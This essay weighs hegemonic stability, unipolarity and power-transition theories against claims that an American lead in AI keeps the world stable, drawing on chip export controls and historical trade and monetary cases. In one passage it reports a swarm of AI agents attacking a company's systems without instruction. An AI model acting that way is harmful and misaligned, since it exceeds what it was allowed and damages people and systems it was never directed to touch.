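# Hegemonic stability, power transitions and the American lead in AI

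## The claim that an American lead in AI keeps the world stable

Many American policymakers, scholars and technology executives argue that the world is safer and more orderly while the United States leads in artificial intelligence. The historian Hal Brands makes the argument most strongly in *Geopolitics of AI* (2026), an eighteen-chapter collection he edited: "the bedrock of stability in the AGI era is US advantage". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is hypothetical AI that roughly matches people at nearly all mental tasks. Amer Alnajar, who quotes that line in a book note for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, reports that Brands also distrusts ideas of stability inherited from the Cold War, which "conceal strategic traps". Brands's reliance on one side's advantage contrasts with the best known of those ideas, mutual vulnerability, which held that neither superpower had a good reason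 to strike first if the other could still destroy it in return.

Scholars of international relations argued over the general form of this claim for decades before anyone applied it to AI. A hegemon is a state strong enough to set and enforce the main rules of the international system. According to hegemonic stability theory, an open and orderly system depends on one dominant state that is willing to bear the burden of maintaining it. Power transition theory holds that the danger is greatest when a dissatisfied rising state (one that wants to change the rules and its own rank) nears or passes the dominant state in power. Under either theory, an American lead in AI could be reassuring or alarming, depending on how large it is, how Washington keeps it and what Beijing expects to follow.

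### How officials and AI executives put it

Official statements emphasize dominance more than stability. In his preamble to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), President Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. The plan's introduction, which researchers at CNAS, a Washington think tank, annotated in *Noteworthy* (2025), predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards and gain the economic and military benefits. (The government's *AI Action Plan* website says "security" instead of "military".) The consultancy American Global Strategies (2026) repeats the prediction and adds that AI leadership is essential to "global stability".

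Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away in AI. The Straits Times took him to mean that even the large US defence budget would fail to protect the country (*US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*).

Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, values a lead largely for what the leader can do with it. In *The Bitter Struggle*, Buchanan and Collins (2026) argue that democracies must not lose the contest, and that how they win may matter most of all. In GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*, he proposes that the United States build a technological lead over China and then use it to put safety first. A preview of the interview, *Can the US beat China at AI?*, adds the condition that the technology must not concentrate too much power in corporations and the state.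 In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he defends the Biden administration's restrictions on chip sales because such chips are used in nuclear weapons work and code-breaking, a reason that would hold even if AGI never arrived.

Two essays from 2024 already contained most of this. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his series *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence would give a "decisive military advantage", comparable perhaps only with nuclear weapons. Superintelligence is hypothetical AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. Aschenbrenner also argued that a lead would make AI development safer. In a tight race each side would drop its precautions for fear of the other, while a country with a lead could use that time to be careful.

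Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a coalition of democracies in *Machines of Loving Grace*, also from 2024. The coalition would secure a clear lead in AI, partly by denying rivals advanced chips, then combine military superiority with an offer to share AI's benefits with countries that joined. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek built models that came close to American ones at lower cost. Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that this made export controls on chips more important. He hoped they would lead to a unipolar world, with one great power that no other state can match, in which only the United States and its allies had the most powerful models.

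Anthropic's fullest statement of this claim is *2028* (2026), which describes two futures. In one, the United States tightens chip controls and stops Chinese laboratories from distilling American models (training their own on the outputs), which locks in an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Democracies then set the norms for AI. In the other, China competes near the frontier, companies on both sides release models sooner with less testing, and governments delay regulation for fear of falling behind. Anthropic calls this neck-and-neck race destabilizing and expects safety talks with China to go best when the American lead is large. Anthropic has a commercial stake in the policy because it competes with the laboratories that the controls would hold back.

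Amodei's position shifted in September 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, because AI has begun to speed up the building of its own successors and because a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being instructed to. His plan starts with outside evaluators in each company, moves to coordination among companies in democracies, and ends with an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

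Under this plan, democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead. Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?* that Amodei thinks Chinese projects could otherwise pull ahead and "be in a position to militarily dominate democracies". Amodei had published a second part by December, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, goes through its principles for legislation, which include a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

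Slowing down while widening the lead is an awkward combination, and *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, criticizes it using a game-theoretic model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The model has two players and four quantities, which are the capability gap, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI (which may exceed the value of winning) and uncertainty about whether the prize exists at all. In one of four outcomes, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. Greater fear of catastrophe on the laggard's part ends that outcome, but cutting its chip supply does not. A larger winner's advantage also shrinks the range of cases in which any agreement is rational, so officials who say that nothing else would matter are describing the hardest case for a deal. The model leaves out allies and companies and does not measure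 how large these quantities really are, but it does show that a case for combining a pause with chip controls would have to explain what the laggard will do.

Beijing rejected Amodei's essay. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson who complained of "fearmongering" and an editorial in the state-run *Global Times* that described the essay as a "Cold War playbook" for containing China.

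### What counts as a lead

The size of a country's lead in AI depends on what one measures. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that American models are about six to seven months ahead in capability. The American lead in computing power is much wider. The United States may have no lead in using AI across its economy, and Anthropic itself warns that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster. Bauschard adds robotics, cyber defence, energy and several other fields to the list, and points out that the same country need not lead in all of them. He would count a difference as a lead only if it changes what one side can do to the other.

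A decisive strategic advantage is much stronger than a lead. It is enough power for one state to impose its preferred outcomes on all others indefinitely. Aschenbrenner's forecast points towards such an advantage. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy* denies that any single threshold in AI confers a decisive advantage, let alone a permanent one. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, and Feldman decline to bet on either view and want a strategy that allows for several futures. Much of the disagreement about American advantage stems from this distinction. "Leading in AI" can describe a country six months ahead in chatbots or a country that nobody can ever again refuse, and evidence about one is of little use in judging the other.

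### Four steps from a lead to stability

The claim has four parts, and each could be false while the others are true.

For the claim to hold, the American lead first has to be real and has to last. Checking this requires tracking the lead over years, using a stated measure, while rivals copy what they can. Mark Leonard, a contributor to Brands's own volume, expects AI to become a commodity, which would erase any first mover's advantage.

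The lead then has to turn into military, economic and diplomatic power. In Senate testimony, Tarun Chhabra (2025) said that American military, economic and scientific leadership "may turn on" winning at the AI frontier. Anthropic's explanation is that a government can field a new capability for finding software flaws or steering drone swarms within weeks, and that AI also speeds up research in semiconductors and biotechnology. Bauschard answers that drones need minerals, factories, energy and trained units, none of which a better model supplies by itself. The test is whether countries that led in earlier technologies as broad as AI, such as electricity, gained power relative to their rivals.

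The third step is that this power reduces conflict. Advocates assert this more than they argue for it. They explain at length why a Chinese lead would be dangerous, but that doesn't show that an American lead would be stabilizing, since a rival that thinks it is running out of time may act while it still can. There is also little research on the question. CNAS (2026) finds that the effect of AGI on competition between the United States and China has received less rigorous attention than the technology itself.

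Last, the leader has to leave important choices open, to others as well as to itself. Buchanan's condition about concentrated power and Amodei's remark that society must have a say in how people use the technology both fall under this requirement. Evidence would be a dominant state that accepted limits when nobody could force it to, and kept to them.

If each step had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain would have about a 40% chance. The steps can also work against one another. A lead big enough to yield general power could also frighten a rival, and a state that no rival dares to fight has less reason to bargain.

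### Two meanings of stability

"Stability" can mean that the great powers do not fight each other. It can also mean an open economic order in which countries trade, borrow and settle disputes under predictable rules. Either can exist without the other. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided direct war for four decades while their blocs traded little. Goods and capital crossed borders freely in the years before 1914, but the great powers still went to war that year.

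Advocates of an American lead don't consistently distinguish military stability from economic stability. Bessent and Aschenbrenner are concerned with war and conquest, while the Action Plan's prediction about standards concerns the economic order. A single policy can also strengthen one kind of stability while weakening the other. Chip controls might preserve a military balance that deters war, but they do so by closing part of a market. KPBS reports that China's Commerce Ministry accuses Washington of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry".

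### Open options, and whose they are

People who make this claim often also promise that if the right country leads, humanity will have time to decide what to do with AI. An option is open when someone can still make a choice, or reverse it, later without giving up too much. This definition is only useful if it specifies who that someone is. For example, a one-year lead gives Washington the option of pausing for some months, but the chip controls that protect the lead take away part of Beijing's option to build frontier models.

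Kumari (2026) warns in *AI slow down* that smaller countries could lose influence over the rules if the two powers treat AI mainly as a race. CFR's *The AI Balance of Power* adds that the leading companies could cut weaker states off from data, computing power or models in a dispute over taxation or content rules. American leadership might therefore keep the peace but still leave these states with a single supplier and no say in the rules.

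Some acts permanently remove an option. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, it cannot recall the copies, and anyone can strip out the model's safeguards, as Anthropic notes. Publication also gives outsiders an option they did not have before. War and the loss of options need to be assessed separately, because a world under one state's permanent control might have no great-power wars but leave everyone else very few choices.

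Theories of international relations give different answers on both counts.

| Theory | Prediction about war and order | Prediction about open options |
|---|---|---|
| Hegemonic stability theory | A dominant state that pays for order sustains an open economy with working rules | Others keep choices within the leader's rules |
| Deterrence through unipolarity | No state dares to fight a leader it cannot match, so great-power war is unlikely | The leader has wide freedom; others have less |
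| Diffusion of general-purpose technology | Power goes to the country that adopts a technology most widely, which may not be the inventor | Followers can still catch up |
| Power transition theory | War is most likely when a dissatisfied challenger nears or passes the leader | The winner of the transition sets the rules |
| Preventive war and the commitment problem | A state that expects lasting decline may attack first, because its rival cannot credibly promise restraint later | Fear of losing choices for good makes war more likely |
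| Balancing | States arm, ally and build substitutes to offset a stronger state | Rivals create options outside the leader's order |
| Strategic restraint | A leader that accepts limits on its power meets less resistance | Choices stay open if the leader cannot easily cast off the limits |

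## How a dominant state is said to supply order

Hegemonic stability theory began as an explanation of the Great Depression. In *The World in Depression, 1929–1939* (1973), the economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued that the slump was so deep and long because no country took responsibility for the world economy. Britain was willing but no longer had the means, and the United States would not take on the role although it could. *A Really Big Question* (Cohen, 2008), a history of the theory, lists the tasks that Kindleberger assigned to a stabiliser. It has to keep its market fairly open to imports so that countries in trouble can still sell their goods, make long-term loans abroad and lend more when business is bad, and supply short-term credit in a crisis. Kindleberger thought that a single country, "one stabilizer", had to do all of this.

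In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), the political scientist Robert Gilpin argued that the strongest members of a society create its rules for their own benefit. In his account, power later shifts, partly because the leader's technology spreads to its rivals, and rising states then try to rewrite the rules for as long as they expect to gain more than they lose by trying. Robert Keohane, who gave the theory its name in 1980 and became its best-known critic, summarised it as the view that international rules are most precise and best obeyed when one country dominates.

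The theory is mainly about trade, lending and money. It makes no direct prediction about war between great powers, apart from Gilpin's point that an order lasts only until a challenger finds it worth overturning. The theory alone therefore does not show that an American lead in AI would prevent war.

### Why one state might pay for everyone

A public good is a benefit that people can enjoy without paying for it and without leaving less for others. Safe sea lanes are the usual example. Kindleberger treated economic stability as a public good. Every country wants it but would prefer that others pay for it, so the world tends to get too little.

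A sufficiently large country can escape this problem, because so much of the benefit comes back to it. Let B be the total benefit of the good to all countries, C its cost, and s the share of the benefit that one country receives. That country will pay the whole cost by itself if

sB > C.

Suppose that the total benefit of a good, B, is 100 and its cost, C, is 30. A state with a 40% share of the benefit would supply the good alone, because it gains 40 and pays 30. The other countries gain 60 between them and pay nothing. Any state with a share above 30% would do the same. Keohane (1982), in *The demand for international regimes*, takes this reasoning from the economist Mancur Olson and adds that large states also have more reason to organise other contributors.

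If the two largest states have 25% each, neither pays alone, since it would spend 30 to gain 25. But if they split the bill, each pays 15 and gains 25. Snidal (1985) based his objection on this possibility in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*. He pointed out that the theory works only if the goods are public and states cannot act together. He thought states could probably act together even where the goods were public, which would make hegemony a special case of international cooperation.

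The two states won't automatically split the bill, though. If each pays only on condition that the other does, a state that pulls out saves 15 but loses 25, so neither has a reason to pull out. But if each expects the other not to pay, a lone payment of 15 buys nothing, and both can keep withholding payment even though they would prefer to cooperate. The economist Thomas Schelling studied groups small enough for members to make their contributions conditional in this way. A dominant state removes the need for such an arrangement, which is an advantage, but a smaller one than Kindleberger claimed.

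Snidal also argued that the decline of a hegemon can leave the world better off. The example can be extended to show how. A more ambitious version of the good would add 50 to the total benefit for a further cost of 22. The state with the 40% share would gain only 20 from the upgrade, so it supplies just the basic version. The others, who are used to getting the good for free, don't offer to help. Two states with 25% each that already share costs would together gain 25 from the upgrade, so they would buy it. The result depends on the numbers and on the two states managing to cooperate, but it shows that less concentrated power need not mean less order.

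### Benevolent and coercive leaders

The hegemon in the example above is benevolent because it pays the whole cost and lets the other states ride free. A coercive hegemon makes them contribute. Suppose it collects 24 from them towards the bill of 30. It then pays 6 itself and gains 34 overall, while the others still keep 36 of their 60. They may resent the arrangement but still prefer it to having no order. If the hegemon collected more than 60, they would be better off without the good.

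A leader that can coerce other states also doesn't need to be as large. A state with a 25% share would not pay 30 by itself for a gain of 25, but it would pay 20 if it could extract the other 10 from others. So whether a country is big enough to supply order depends partly on what it can make other countries do.

To collect contributions from other states, the leader has to be able to punish those who refuse, and the economist Barry Eichengreen doubted that it would usually want to punish them. His *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System* (1987) models two countries that can each devalue their currency to take output from the other. Every devaluation disrupts the monetary system, and the disruption harms each country in proportion to its size.

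Suppose a devaluation shifts output worth 30 to the country that devalues, and the disruption costs the two countries 100 in total, shared in proportion to their size. If they are equal in size, each would bear 50, so neither devalues. If one makes up only a fifth of the total, it would bear 20 and gain 30, so it devalues. The large country could win back its 30 by devaluing in return, but it would bear 80 of the second disruption, so it accepts the loss.

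In this model, the leading country has good reason to follow the rules itself but little reason to punish smaller countries that break them. Eichengreen found that a system of similarly sized countries was the most likely to be stable, which is nearly the opposite of what hegemonic stability theory predicts. This result depends on the assumption that punishing one country damages a system that everyone uses. A leader that can cut off one offender without disrupting anyone else's supply is in a much stronger position.

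### Trade openness since 1820

The best-known historical test of the theory concerns trade. Krasner (1976), in *State Power and the Structure of International Trade*, started from four things governments want: political power, national income, economic growth and social stability. An open trading system gives a large and advanced state more of the first three and does little harm to the fourth. Its income rises, and so does its growth while its technological lead is increasing. Foreign trade is a small part of its economy, so changes in world markets disrupt it less. It also gains political power, because closing its market would hurt it less than its partners.

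Small states generally choose openness as well, since they gain much from trade and have little power to lose. The choices of middle-sized states are harder to predict and depend partly on what the leader offers or threatens. Krasner concluded that openness is most likely while a hegemon is rising.

He measured openness by tariff levels, the ratio of trade to national income, and the concentration of trade within regional blocs. He then compared changes in openness with changes in the relative position of Britain and the United States.

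| Period | Leading state | Trade | Does the theory fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–1879 | Britain, rising | Opened | Yes |
| 1880–1900 | Britain, starting to decline | Closed modestly | Yes |
| 1900–1913 | Britain, declining further | Opened | No |
| 1919–1939 | United States, the largest economy | Closed, sharply in the 1930s | No |
| 1945–1960 | United States, dominant | Opened | Yes |
| 1960 to the mid-1970s | United States, in relative decline | Opened further | No |

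The theory fits three of the six periods Krasner examined. Policy lagged behind power. Britain kept to free trade long after its position had weakened, and the United States adopted it long after becoming the largest economy. He argued that a government's earlier choices create interest groups that later governments cannot overrule. Free trade strengthened British exporters and the financiers of the City of London, and ruined many of the farmers who might have opposed it. In the United States, a century of tariffs had built up protected industries, which had easy access to the congressional committees that set the rates. Only a catastrophe such as the Depression or a world war could break the pattern.

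This account is believable, but it makes the theory harder to test. If policy can lag behind power by several decades, then an open economy under a declining hegemon and a closed economy under a rising one both count as delayed effects. The sample also included only two hegemons. Still, a country's power is not a reliable guide to its policy. In the 1920s, the United States had the largest economy in the world and used its position mostly to protect its own producers.

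### Britain and the gold standard

Even the first period, which fits best, is open to dispute. Britain began to lower its trade barriers in the 1820s, and in 1846 it abolished the Corn Laws, which had protected British farmers from imported grain. The Cobden-Chevalier Treaty of 1860 with France led to similar agreements across Europe. But Krasner reports that Louis Napoleon signed it mainly for good relations with Britain, and cared less about the treaty's economic effects. The United States, whose economy was larger than Britain's by 1860, kept its high tariffs throughout, and Britain had no way to persuade or force it to lower them.

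British leadership was also much less benevolent in some places than in others. European governments could negotiate, but Britain forced India into the world economy, intervened often in Latin America and opened much of the African interior through colonial expansion. All of this counts as openness by Krasner's measures, even though the countries concerned had little say. By the early 1980s some scholars, including Timothy McKeown and Arthur Stein, whose papers Keohane cites, had begun to question whether Britain had been a hegemon in any meaningful sense.

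The gold standard raises a similar doubt. Member governments promised to exchange their currencies for gold at a fixed rate. Eichengreen describes a more collective arrangement than the traditional view, in which the Bank of England managed the system. When the Bank raised its interest rate to attract gold, central banks on the Continent raised theirs to protect their own reserves. The money then came out of countries beyond Europe, whose financial markets were too thin to resist, and most of the crises in which countries could no longer keep the gold promise happened there. Europe's financial centres shared the stability, partly at the expense of the weakest members.

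The Bank of England was not obviously a lender of last resort either. Kindleberger himself noted that in the crises of 1873, 1890 and 1907 it would have been the *borrower* of last resort, with Paris as the likely lender. Eichengreen thinks Britain mattered more as a point of reference. Other central banks found it easier to coordinate when they could follow one leading bank's policy, and they did not have to be forced to follow it.

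### The interwar collapse and the American recovery programme

The interwar years provide the strongest support for Kindleberger. Central banks competed for gold by raising interest rates. The increases largely cancelled out, so the banks failed to attract the gold but restricted credit everywhere. France's share of the world's monetary gold rose from 13% to 28% between 1928 and 1932. By the end of 1932, France and the United States together held nearly 63% of the gold in central banks.

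The United States raised its tariffs in 1922 and again in 1930, and other countries retaliated. It also refused to link what its allies owed it with the reparations they were collecting from Germany. Both sets of payments depended on American loans to Germany, which lenders cut back at the end of the 1920s.

It is less clear that a hegemon would have prevented the collapse. In 1931 Britain quickly borrowed $650 million in New York and Paris but still abandoned gold that September. Eichengreen thinks a much larger loan might have worked if investors were only panicking. If they had correctly seen that the British economy was out of balance, it would only have delayed the exit from gold by some months. No dominant state stepped in, but the leading central banks also failed to cooperate, and we cannot tell from a single episode whether a hegemon or cooperation would have been enough.

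After 1945 the United States took on the stabilising role that Kindleberger thought it should have taken on earlier. It held about 60% of the world's gold, gave Europe $11.6 billion in Marshall Plan grants between 1948 and 1952, and accepted European and Japanese exports even where their governments subsidised them. Eichengreen considers this the clearest case of a hegemon acting as stabiliser. Historians argue about American motives, since Washington also used the aid to obtain concessions, including equal trading rights for Germany.

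The arrangement lasted only as long as the American lead was enormous. By the 1960s, when several currencies came under pressure, a group of ten rich countries organised the rescues. After Britain devalued in 1967, the United States and its partners sold $3 billion of gold to defend the dollar's fixed price. The United States supplied $2.2 billion of this, and its partners supplied the rest even though they could have bet against the dollar instead.

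The system was also weakening its leader, the United States. Other countries needed a growing supply of dollars for their reserves, but each extra dollar was another claim on a limited American gold stock. The economist Robert Triffin had foreseen this in 1947. Eichengreen argues more generally that when a hegemon stabilises the system, it tends to weaken its ability to do so later.

### Cooperation after American dominance

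By the 1970s American dominance seemed to be over. Cohen gives the figures that persuaded people at the time. America's share of world output fell from a third in 1950 to less than a quarter in 1975, and its share of world trade fell from about 33% in 1948 to less than 24%. In 1971 the United States stopped exchanging dollars for gold. If order depends on a hegemon, the rules on trade and money should have weakened too.

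In *After Hegemony* (1984), Keohane explained why international regimes need not collapse when the hegemon that supported them declines. Political scientists define regimes as the principles, rules and procedures that governments expect one another to follow on a given subject. A hegemon may do much to create a regime, but regimes are easier to maintain than to create. Governments that have already negotiated rules and learned what to expect from each other lose something if they let the rules collapse.

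Keohane said that governments cooperate when their policies conflict, or might, and they adjust those policies through bargaining, often with threats as well as rewards. He considered harmony, in which governments' interests already agree, to be rare. Cooperation in his sense is therefore compatible with hegemony, but it can also continue without a hegemon.

Much of what followed supports him. Trade kept growing faster than the major economies through 1974, and governments opened new multilateral trade negotiations in 1975. The oil-importing countries founded the International Energy Agency in 1974, with a scheme for sharing oil in emergencies. The record is mixed because fixed exchange rates collapsed, but the conditions of the 1930s did not return.

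However, the United States may never have lost its hegemony. Susan Strange, a British scholar of political economy, called this loss a myth in 1987, pointing out that the country still led in technology, finance and services. Its early post-war figures had been abnormally high because other industrial countries lay in ruins. In 2000 Keohane conceded that Strange had been right and that the title of his book was premature.

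If American hegemony continued through the 1970s, Keohane loses his clearest example of rules lasting after hegemony ended. Krasner's last period is also no longer much of a problem for the theory, because trade opened while the hegemon was still there. Keohane's logical point is unaffected, since it requires only that a few large states can sometimes do what one did before. But nobody has yet seen how the post-war economic order would work with the United States as an ordinary member.

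### What an AI leader supplies to other countries

In AI, the nearest equivalents of Kindleberger's tasks would be giving other countries access to chips and models, setting safety standards, defending everyone against attacks carried out with AI, and coordinating the response to an emergency. Some of these are much further from being public goods than others. Economists call something a club good when members can share it without using it up but can exclude outsiders. A supplier that can also withdraw the good from a particular customer to win some other dispute has leverage.

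Advanced chips are not a public good, because one buyer's chip is unavailable to the next and Washington can refuse an export licence. Washington's terms changed repeatedly in 2025. In January the Biden administration issued a rule that would have sorted countries into three groups with different access, but the Trump administration withdrew it in May. That month, as part of a deal on American chips, the United Arab Emirates agreed to finance or build data centres in the United States at least as large as those it was building at home. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. The United States was acting as a coercive hegemon in the technical sense, meaning a leader that makes others pay for access, although the buyers plainly thought access was worth the price.

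The American AI Exports Program is closer to the benevolent version, but with conditions. In July 2025, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set it up. Groups of companies propose complete packages, from chips and data centre equipment to models, security measures and finished applications, and name the countries where they hope to sell them. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. One of the order's stated aims is to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries. A country that buys a package may gain a great deal, but it will also depend on American suppliers for repairs, upgrades and further licences.

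Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, is a club whose members declare that they will work together to secure the supply chain for AI, including minerals, energy, chip manufacturing and data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Australia and Britain were among the first to sign, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined in early 2026. The name recalls the Pax Britannica and Pax Americana, the two periods on which Kindleberger based his argument.

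However, the membership list fits Snidal's argument better. American companies design the leading AI chips, but a Taiwanese company manufactures most of them, using machines that only a Dutch company can build. No single country could supply this good, however large its share of the benefit, so even American leadership in chips is a form of collective action.

A model comes closer to being a public good when a company publishes its weights, because anyone can then copy them and one country's use doesn't reduce another's. The White House's AI Action Plan encourages American companies to publish weights. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have done so for some of their strongest models, so China, the challenger, has been supplying a public good alongside the United States, the leader. But a copy is of little use to a country that lacks the chips to run it. American companies offer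 most of their strongest models only through paid services, which they or their government can shut off.

Safety standards are almost by nature a public good, because anyone can copy a published standard for free. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology released its framework for managing AI risks in 2023, and any government or company can use it. Standards also give others something to coordinate around, as Eichengreen thought Britain's monetary policy did, but this requires other countries to believe that the leader will keep to them. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration that dozens of other countries had accepted. So the United States supplies technical guidance but has been much less willing to lead on shared political commitments.

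One of the purest public goods that the United States provides for defence against AI-enabled attacks is a catalogue of known software flaws, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme. An American government agency funds it, and defenders all over the world use it for free. So much software runs in the United States that funding the catalogue makes sense even if no other country contributes, as in the formula above. In April 2025 the contract came within a day of lapsing before the agency extended it, and the European Union opened its own vulnerability database the following month. Access to the AI models that are best at finding new flaws is not a public good, because the companies that own them decide who gets it. But once someone repairs a flaw in widely used software, everyone who installs the repair benefits.

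The American AI policies with the most money and diplomacy behind them concern goods that Washington can withhold, which changes the theory's prediction about order. In Eichengreen's model, the leader tolerates small offenders because punishing them would damage a monetary system on which it also depends. A leader that refuses chips to one country loses a customer but doesn't disrupt data centres elsewhere. An AI hegemon could therefore enforce its rules more easily than Britain or the United States could enforce monetary ones, at least until its customers find other suppliers. Because the leader can withhold these goods, its customers also have fewer choices of their own than they would if the goods were public.

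Krasner's theory also gives less reason to expect openness in AI than in ordinary trade. Krasner warned that an open system for technology can give competitors the knowledge they need to catch up, and that a large state avoids this only by staying ahead. A leader that believes this will open its AI market to friends and close it to its main rival. During the Cold War, the American-led economy was also open mainly to one side, and the Soviet Union traded within its own bloc. Such an arrangement can bring order among its members while doing little about the relationship in which a great-power war is most likely to start.

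Such a gap would matter most in emergency coordination. Kindleberger's lender of last resort helps countries in trouble because their collapse would spread, and an AI incident could spread in a similar way, through shared software or copies of a model running in many countries. Help might consist of computing power, technical staff or early warning of a flaw. The oil-sharing scheme of 1974 shows that governments can agree on emergency help in advance without one of them paying for everything. Neither the export programme nor the Pax Silica declaration obliges the United States to provide such help, and both leave out China, where many of the affected systems could be running.

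## Whether overwhelming superiority deters challengers

Kindleberger and Krasner explained why a dominant state might keep markets open, but not why it would stop great powers from fighting each other. The political scientist William Wohlforth offered a reason in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), where he argued that unipolarity was both durable and peaceful, and that the main threat to it was American withdrawal from world affairs. Most scholars at the time expected American dominance to be brief. The columnist Charles Krauthammer had called it a "unipolar moment" in 1990, but the American lead grew over the next decade. Brooks and Wohlforth (2002), in *American Primacy in Perspective*, point to the collapse of the Soviet Union, Russia's deepening decline and Japan's stagnation.

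### Why a large margin might keep the peace

In earlier periods the strongest states competed for leadership, and some of the largest wars grew out of that rivalry. According to Wohlforth, American superiority ended this competition. No other country could follow a policy that depended on beating the United States in a war or a long rivalry, so none was likely to start either.

Other states could still try to combine against the leader. Suppose the leader has 50 units of military power and six other states have 10 each. The six outweigh it only if they all join and fight as effectively as a single country. If poor coordination reduces their combined strength by a quarter, they have 45 and fall short. Each of them also risks angering the leader while the coalition is forming, so most will prefer to side with the leader or stay out of its way.

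Wohlforth thought geography made a coalition even less likely. Past coalitions formed against states in the middle of a continent, such as France and Germany, whose neighbours had reason to fear invasion. Oceans separate the United States from the other strong states, and a country that armed itself against Washington would alarm its own neighbours first.

A large margin should also make it harder to start a war by mistake. Wohlforth wrote that if the United States took sides in a quarrel, there could be "little doubt about which party will prevail". Smaller rivals would then also have less reason to fight each other, as long as Washington stayed involved.

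Bargaining theory complicates this last point. The American Prospect's *How does unipolarity effect the likelihood of war?* explains that if everyone can see that the leader has become stronger, the others should concede more, and the likelihood of war should stay the same. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. If the leader has a 50% chance of winning, war is worth 40 on average to each side, so both prefer any settlement that gives the leader between 40 and 60. If the leader's chance is 90%, the range moves to between 80 and 100. The leader gets much more, but the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war is still 20 wide.

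Suppose the true odds are even but each side overrates its own chances by 15 percentage points. Each thinks war is worth 55, and no settlement can give both of them that much. In this model, superiority promotes peace only if it reduces such errors. It probably does when both sides can count the ships and aircraft. But a weaker state can know who would win and still misjudge whether the leader will fight.

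### Why Waltz and Layne expected a counterweight

Balance-of-power theorists expected American dominance to provoke opposition. Kenneth Waltz reasoned that no authority above states can protect them, so even if a dominant power shows restraint, "weaker states will worry about its future behavior". They respond by building up their own forces or finding allies. Christopher Layne predicted in 1993 that new great powers would end unipolarity between 2000 and 2010, and in 2006 he was still forecasting its "coming end".

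Waltz and Layne see a bigger margin of superiority as a reason for other states to balance, while Wohlforth thinks that beyond some point it makes balancing too expensive to try. Nobody specified that point in advance, so his claim is hard to refute. If other states did balance the United States, he could reply that the system was no longer unipolar. Lind (2024) notes that scholars often debate the rise and fall of great powers without a threshold for what counts as one, and derives thresholds from the states that historians accept as great powers between 1820 and 1990.

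### Wars between the leader and weaker states

Nuno Monteiro agreed with Wohlforth that great-power war is impossible in a unipolar world, which is partly true by definition because such a world has only one great power. But he argued in *Unrest Assured* (2011) that unipolarity encourages other kinds of war.

Monteiro divides the remaining states into major powers, which can deter the leader from attacking, and minor powers, which cannot. The major powers include every nuclear-armed state apart from the United States. By this test, North Korea is a major power and Japan, despite its wealth, is a minor one.

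During the Cold War, a small state in trouble with one superpower could look to the other for help, so a local dispute could grow into a confrontation between the two. With only one great power left, the small state has no patron. Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained after the Gulf War of 1991 that "we don't have a patron anymore".

Most minor powers give way to the leader and lose some independence in foreign policy. A few resist, often because the leader supports a neighbour they are quarrelling with. They have no one to protect them, so they try to protect themselves, ideally with nuclear weapons. The leader then has a reason to attack before they succeed. Monteiro later studied this problem with Alexandre Debs.

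The form of conflict depends on the leader's strategy. A leader pursuing what Monteiro calls defensive dominance tries to preserve existing borders, alignments and the distribution of power. A frightened minor power may still arm itself, or test how much change the leader will tolerate. Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait in 1990 believing that the United States would not oppose him. In 1999 Serbian leaders misjudged how much violence in Kosovo the United States would accept. They counted on Russia, but it eventually pressed them to accept NATO's terms.

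Under offensive dominance, the leader tries to change the existing order in its favour, for example by overthrowing a hostile government. Monteiro's main case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Two weeks after Baghdad fell, North Korean officials told the Americans that their country had nuclear weapons. *The Past and Future of War* supports his view that a leading state may not be satisfied with its position, counting dominant powers seeking hegemony, such as Spain under Philip II, among the most aggressive states in its historical cases.

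The leader can also disengage by giving up its alliances and bringing its forces home. This would keep it out of wars but allow regional powers to fight one another. Monteiro thinks disengagement has to be complete and worldwide, because minor powers will keep arming if they believe the leader might return. The United States has never tried this, so his prediction is untested.

Wohlforth accepted much of this criticism. In *Article Review 17* (2012) he conceded that his original argument relied on the United States choosing to provide security abroad but did not explain why it would, and that the argument covered only conflict among major powers.

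In *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014), Monteiro argues that American military superiority could last if Washington stayed engaged abroad and accommodated China's economic growth. He recommends this strategy even though the United States would have to fight frequent wars. Keeping an American lead in AI by holding back China's economy would depart from it.

### The record since 1991

Monteiro calculated how much of their time great powers had spent at war since 1816, counting each year that one great power existed as one great-power year.

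| Period | Great-power years spent at war | Wars begun per great-power year |
|---|---|---|
| Several great powers, 1816–1945 | 18% | 4.2% |
| Two great powers, 1946–1989 | 16% | 3.4% |
| One great power, 1990–2011 | 59% | 18.2% |

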